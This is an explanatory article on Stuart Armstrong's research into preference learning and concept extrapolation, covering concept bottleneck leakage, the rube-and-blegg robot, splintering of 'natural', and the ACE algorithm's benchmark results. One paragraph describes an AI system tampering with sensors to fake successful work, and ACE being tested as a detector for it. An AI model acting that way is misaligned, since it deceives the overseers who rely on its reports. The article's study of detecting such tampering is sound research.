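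A developer can check for leakage by rounding every score to yes or no and seeing whether accuracy drops. In the politeness example, rounding would give every reply the same answer, so the model could no longer predict which ones the person likes. The developer can also correct a concept's score by hand and see whether the label changes as it should. Training the second stage on yes-or-no answers prevents this kind of leakage, but it lowers accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters.

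Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez addressed that drawback in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They added unnamed concepts to hold the missing information and let each concept's prediction depend on the others. The resulting models were about as accurate as leaky ones, and their named concepts were much more accurate. But nobody knows in advance what an unnamed concept represents, so part of the explanation is lost.

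Another remedy is to reject inputs unlike those in the training data. Marconato, Passerini and Teso did this in *GlanceNets* (2022), and it prevented leakage in a version of the digit experiment. Rejecting inputs is a problem for somebody extending a few judgements to new cases, because those are the cases that need a score.

### Purple cubes and a missing boundary

Some concepts fail because people never had to decide where they end. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the robot has learned to sort red cubes and blue eggs when purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive. Armstrong describes three ways to extend its preferences:

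- The robot ignores purple objects and keeps its old preferences about the rest.
- The robot treats an object that is 60 per cent rube as a rube with 60 per cent of the reward.
- The robot uses the two spare bins in the room for purple cubes and purple eggs, so that its task becomes finding the best of four bins for each object.

All three agree about every red cube and blue egg, so no test on the original objects can tell them apart. The difficulty appears only when an object falls between the categories. Armstrong says the choice depends on how the learning algorithm extends concepts, on defaults that the designers set, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

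Each option has a drawback. Ignoring purple objects requires a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube. Two objects on either side of that boundary can look almost identical, yet under the robot's corrected values the one inside is worth 9.84 in the right bin and the one outside is worth nothing. Scaling the reward avoids this jump but requires a way to measure how much of a rube something is. Using four bins changes the task, and a finer classification may never have been part of the robot's goal.

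The robot in the last section gave more weight to sharp edges than to roundness, which made the purple icosahedron 55 per cent rube and 45 per cent blegg. If the reward scales with both shares, putting the object in the rube bin earns 0.55 × 9.84 and loses 0.45 × 9.22, a total of about 1.3. With the two weights reversed, the same action loses about 0.6. The choice of weights therefore changes which bin is better, but little reward is at stake either way. Scaling limits the damage from an unclear boundary, provided that the shares are close to even. A robot that wrongly took the object for a nearly pure rube would act as confidently as it does with a real rube.

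Next, Armstrong sends stranger objects down the belt, including some that are alive, change shape, float or glow. The robot can press a button that stops them from appearing. If its utility function counts only rubes and bleggs in bins, the button is worth nothing, because the robot can ignore the strange objects. If the function also penalises rubes that leave on the belt, a cautious robot might press the button in case one of the objects counts as a rube. Armstrong notes that the button can't be worth more than the largest penalty for ignoring an object, which for a possible rube is the 4.44 from the first utility function.

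An unpleasant result of this caution is that the robot would shut out living, glowing creatures because it can't tell whether they are cubes. They might be valuable for reasons its preferences don't cover, and nobody will find out if they are once it has pressed the button.

### When "natural" comes apart

A concept can also fail completely when the qualities people associate with it no longer occur together. Armstrong's example is a preference for "natural" products. People with this preference often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, though "natural" doesn't mean any of these. If the three qualities occur together in the products a person knows, the person's judgements don't show which of them matters when a new product has only some.

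Suppose two shoppers care about all three qualities. The first gives health a weight of 3 and the others 1 each, and the second gives tradition 3 and the others 1 each.

| Product | Healthy | Traditional | Non-polluting | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-grown carrots | yes | yes | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Protein grown in a clean factory | yes | no | yes | 4 | 2 |
| Fish smoked over a dirty fire | no | yes | no | 1 | 3 |

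Both shoppers call the carrots natural and like them best, but they rank the other two products in opposite orders. A system can detect that "natural" no longer works as a single label when the word's connotations start to imply different judgements about the same case.

Armstrong's remedy is to fall back on the connotations of "natural", such as "healthy" and "non-polluting", which apply to factory protein more clearly than "natural" does. This requires knowing how much weight each person gives to each connotation, which can't be inferred from their judgements about carrots. Asking about products that have some of these qualities but not others would help. The remedy also fails for people who value naturalness for its own sake, because a score made of health, tradition and pollution leaves that out.

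The same problem arises with a preference against artificial genetic modification. Armstrong says selective breeding with the same result would satisfy some versions of the preference but not others. Someone who worries about modern laboratory techniques might accept a selectively bred plant, while someone who distrusts any attempt to optimise living things might reject both the bred plant and the modified one. He suggests meta-preferences could be very relevant here, but a person who has never thought about the difference may not have one that settles the question.

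### Less weight for extreme cases

Armstrong proposes giving less weight to partial preferences about situations far from ordinary life, or equivalently treating them as more uncertain. One of his examples is what to do if plants were conscious. It isn't clear that a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense people understand, so their feelings about plants are poor evidence about this case. Some preferences about extreme situations also rest on factual mistakes. For example, people imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for a long time, when the satisfaction would soon fade.

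A lower weight limits how far these preferences can override everyday ones. Suppose somebody's preference about conscious plants has a weight of 8 and conflicts with an everyday preference of weight 6. If the first weight is halved to 4, the everyday preference outweighs it. But halving the weights of all preferences about a world of conscious plants does not change the ranking of outcomes within that world, so it does not help a system that already has to act there.

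The penalty can also override the person's own preferences. Armstrong points out that someone may be very certain about an extreme case, and that the penalty comes from the designers, not that person. For example, a religious believer's strongest preferences might concern heaven and hell, which Armstrong lists among the extreme situations.

He adds that a system could give ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative value, so that it avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. This postpones questions that nobody can answer yet, but the system also misses some good outcomes because they are unfamiliar. Avoidance stops working if every available option is strange, or if doing nothing also leads to a strange situation.

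### Concept extrapolation

In his later work, Armstrong studied how to carry a concept into new situations rather than how to avoid those situations. He calls the breakdown of the features behind a goal *model splintering*, and the repair *concept extrapolation*. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a concept may have one clear successor or several. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two: the physical quantity that a modern physicist would define, and how hot something feels.

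The main example is a set of labelled pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A classifier can fit the labels using either the face or the word. If new pictures include an unsmiling face with the word "happy", the system should detect that the two features no longer match and produce a candidate classifier for each.

The system can use unlabelled images to work out which candidate features to consider. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show either two 0s or two 1s, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit also predicts the label. If the unlabelled images include a 0 above a 1, the top and bottom digits become the useful candidates. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, other features become the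 useful candidates. Unlabelled data can't help the system distinguish features that always occur together in it. In the shopping example, data containing only home-grown vegetables would never show that health and tradition differ.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called ACE, which they describe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). It trains two or more classifiers that all have to match the labels. On the unlabelled cases, it finds those where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently. For two classifiers with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of answering yes, the probability that only the first answers yes is

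p₁(1 − p₂)

If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.45 for a picture, this comes to 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the opposite disagreement. If the picture's value is among the highest, ACE trains the first classifier towards yes and the second towards no. The developer sets a minimum share of cases on which the concepts should differ. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a share of 10 per cent, ACE trains the classifiers to disagree on 100 and lets them agree on the rest. A few labels on the new cases can then show which classifier learned the intended concept.

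Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds. In most training pictures, the background matches the bird. The table shows accuracy for the type of bird, for the background, and for the type of bird in the combination of bird and background where accuracy is lowest. DivDis, an earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), also learns several classifiers.

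| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| ACE, minimum share 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum share 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with a share of 50 per cent recognises birds only slightly better than DivDis, and the difference is within the variation between runs. It recognises backgrounds much better, which suggests that it separated the two concepts more cleanly.

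The test is harder when the labelled data contain no exceptions to the misleading correlation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* predicts that the usual remedies will fail in this case, since they were designed for milder correlations and don't use the unlabelled cases. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets of this kind and varied how often the two concepts differed in the unlabelled data. With the minimum share of disagreements set at 10 per cent, ACE did best when the true rate was also 10 per cent. With the minimum set at 50 per cent, ACE did best when the true rate was 50 per cent or more, but did badly at lower rates because it had to produce disagreements where the concepts agreed.

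So the developer has to know roughly how often the concepts would give different labels to unlabelled cases. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many values for this rate and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the fit. That gave a useful signal on four image datasets, but they set the cut-off using the true rates and the test results. They also used the true test labels to decide which classifier matched which concept. The experiments therefore show that ACE can produce the right classifier, but they don't show that someone with only a few labels would choose it.

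They also applied ACE to a problem closer to AI safety, in which it had to tell real successes from faked ones when an AI system might have tampered with the sensors that report on its work. ACE trained on labelled cases with reliable sensors and unlabelled cases with possible tampering. On a dataset about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the AUC of the best method, a specialised one that looks for evidence of tampering. On a dataset of generated stories, ACE beat the ordinary methods but not the specialised one. ACE did not use the individual sensor readings that the specialised method relies on, so it might be more useful against a system that leaves no trace of failed tampering.

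Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee useful candidates because, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge, the classifiers may match all the labels but disagree about an irrelevant feature. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* examined earlier methods of this type on Waterbirds and another image dataset. Using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and the best choice depended on the unlabelled data. Training more classifiers did not solve the problem.

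### Choosing between candidates

Suppose an AI system can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of happy people. Armstrong thinks finding a good candidate goal is harder than choosing it from a list. In the interview with AXRP, he says that asking a person to choose works for current systems, but he regards it as a stopgap that will eventually fail. The system could instead act cautiously across all the candidates, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores.

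| Plan | Score for happy people | Score for videos | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only videos | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Only people | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Some of each | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |

The system chooses the mixed plan because each extra point adds less than the one before. This avoids the worst outcome, but half the effort goes into videos that nobody wanted. The result also depends on the list of candidates. If happy people are not on the list, combining the other candidates will not add them.

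Caution fails when two candidate extrapolations are direct opposites, because anything that raises the score under one lowers it under the other. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of a man who wants a high bank balance. Everything he has done so far fits the extrapolation that he will always want this, but it also fits the extrapolation that he will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After the blockchain reaches that length, no compromise satisfies both.

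Armstrong answers that a real preference of the second kind should leave some trace in the man's present behaviour or statements, and that people's meta-preferences generally count against sudden reversals. A system could therefore ignore a reversal unless it had evidence for one. This rule is sensible for bank balances, and it depends on the kind of outside assumption about human wants that Mindermann and Armstrong showed is unavoidable. Armstrong describes the cautious mixture as a placeholder, and hopes experiments will show which assumptions remain reliable as systems meet less familiar cases.
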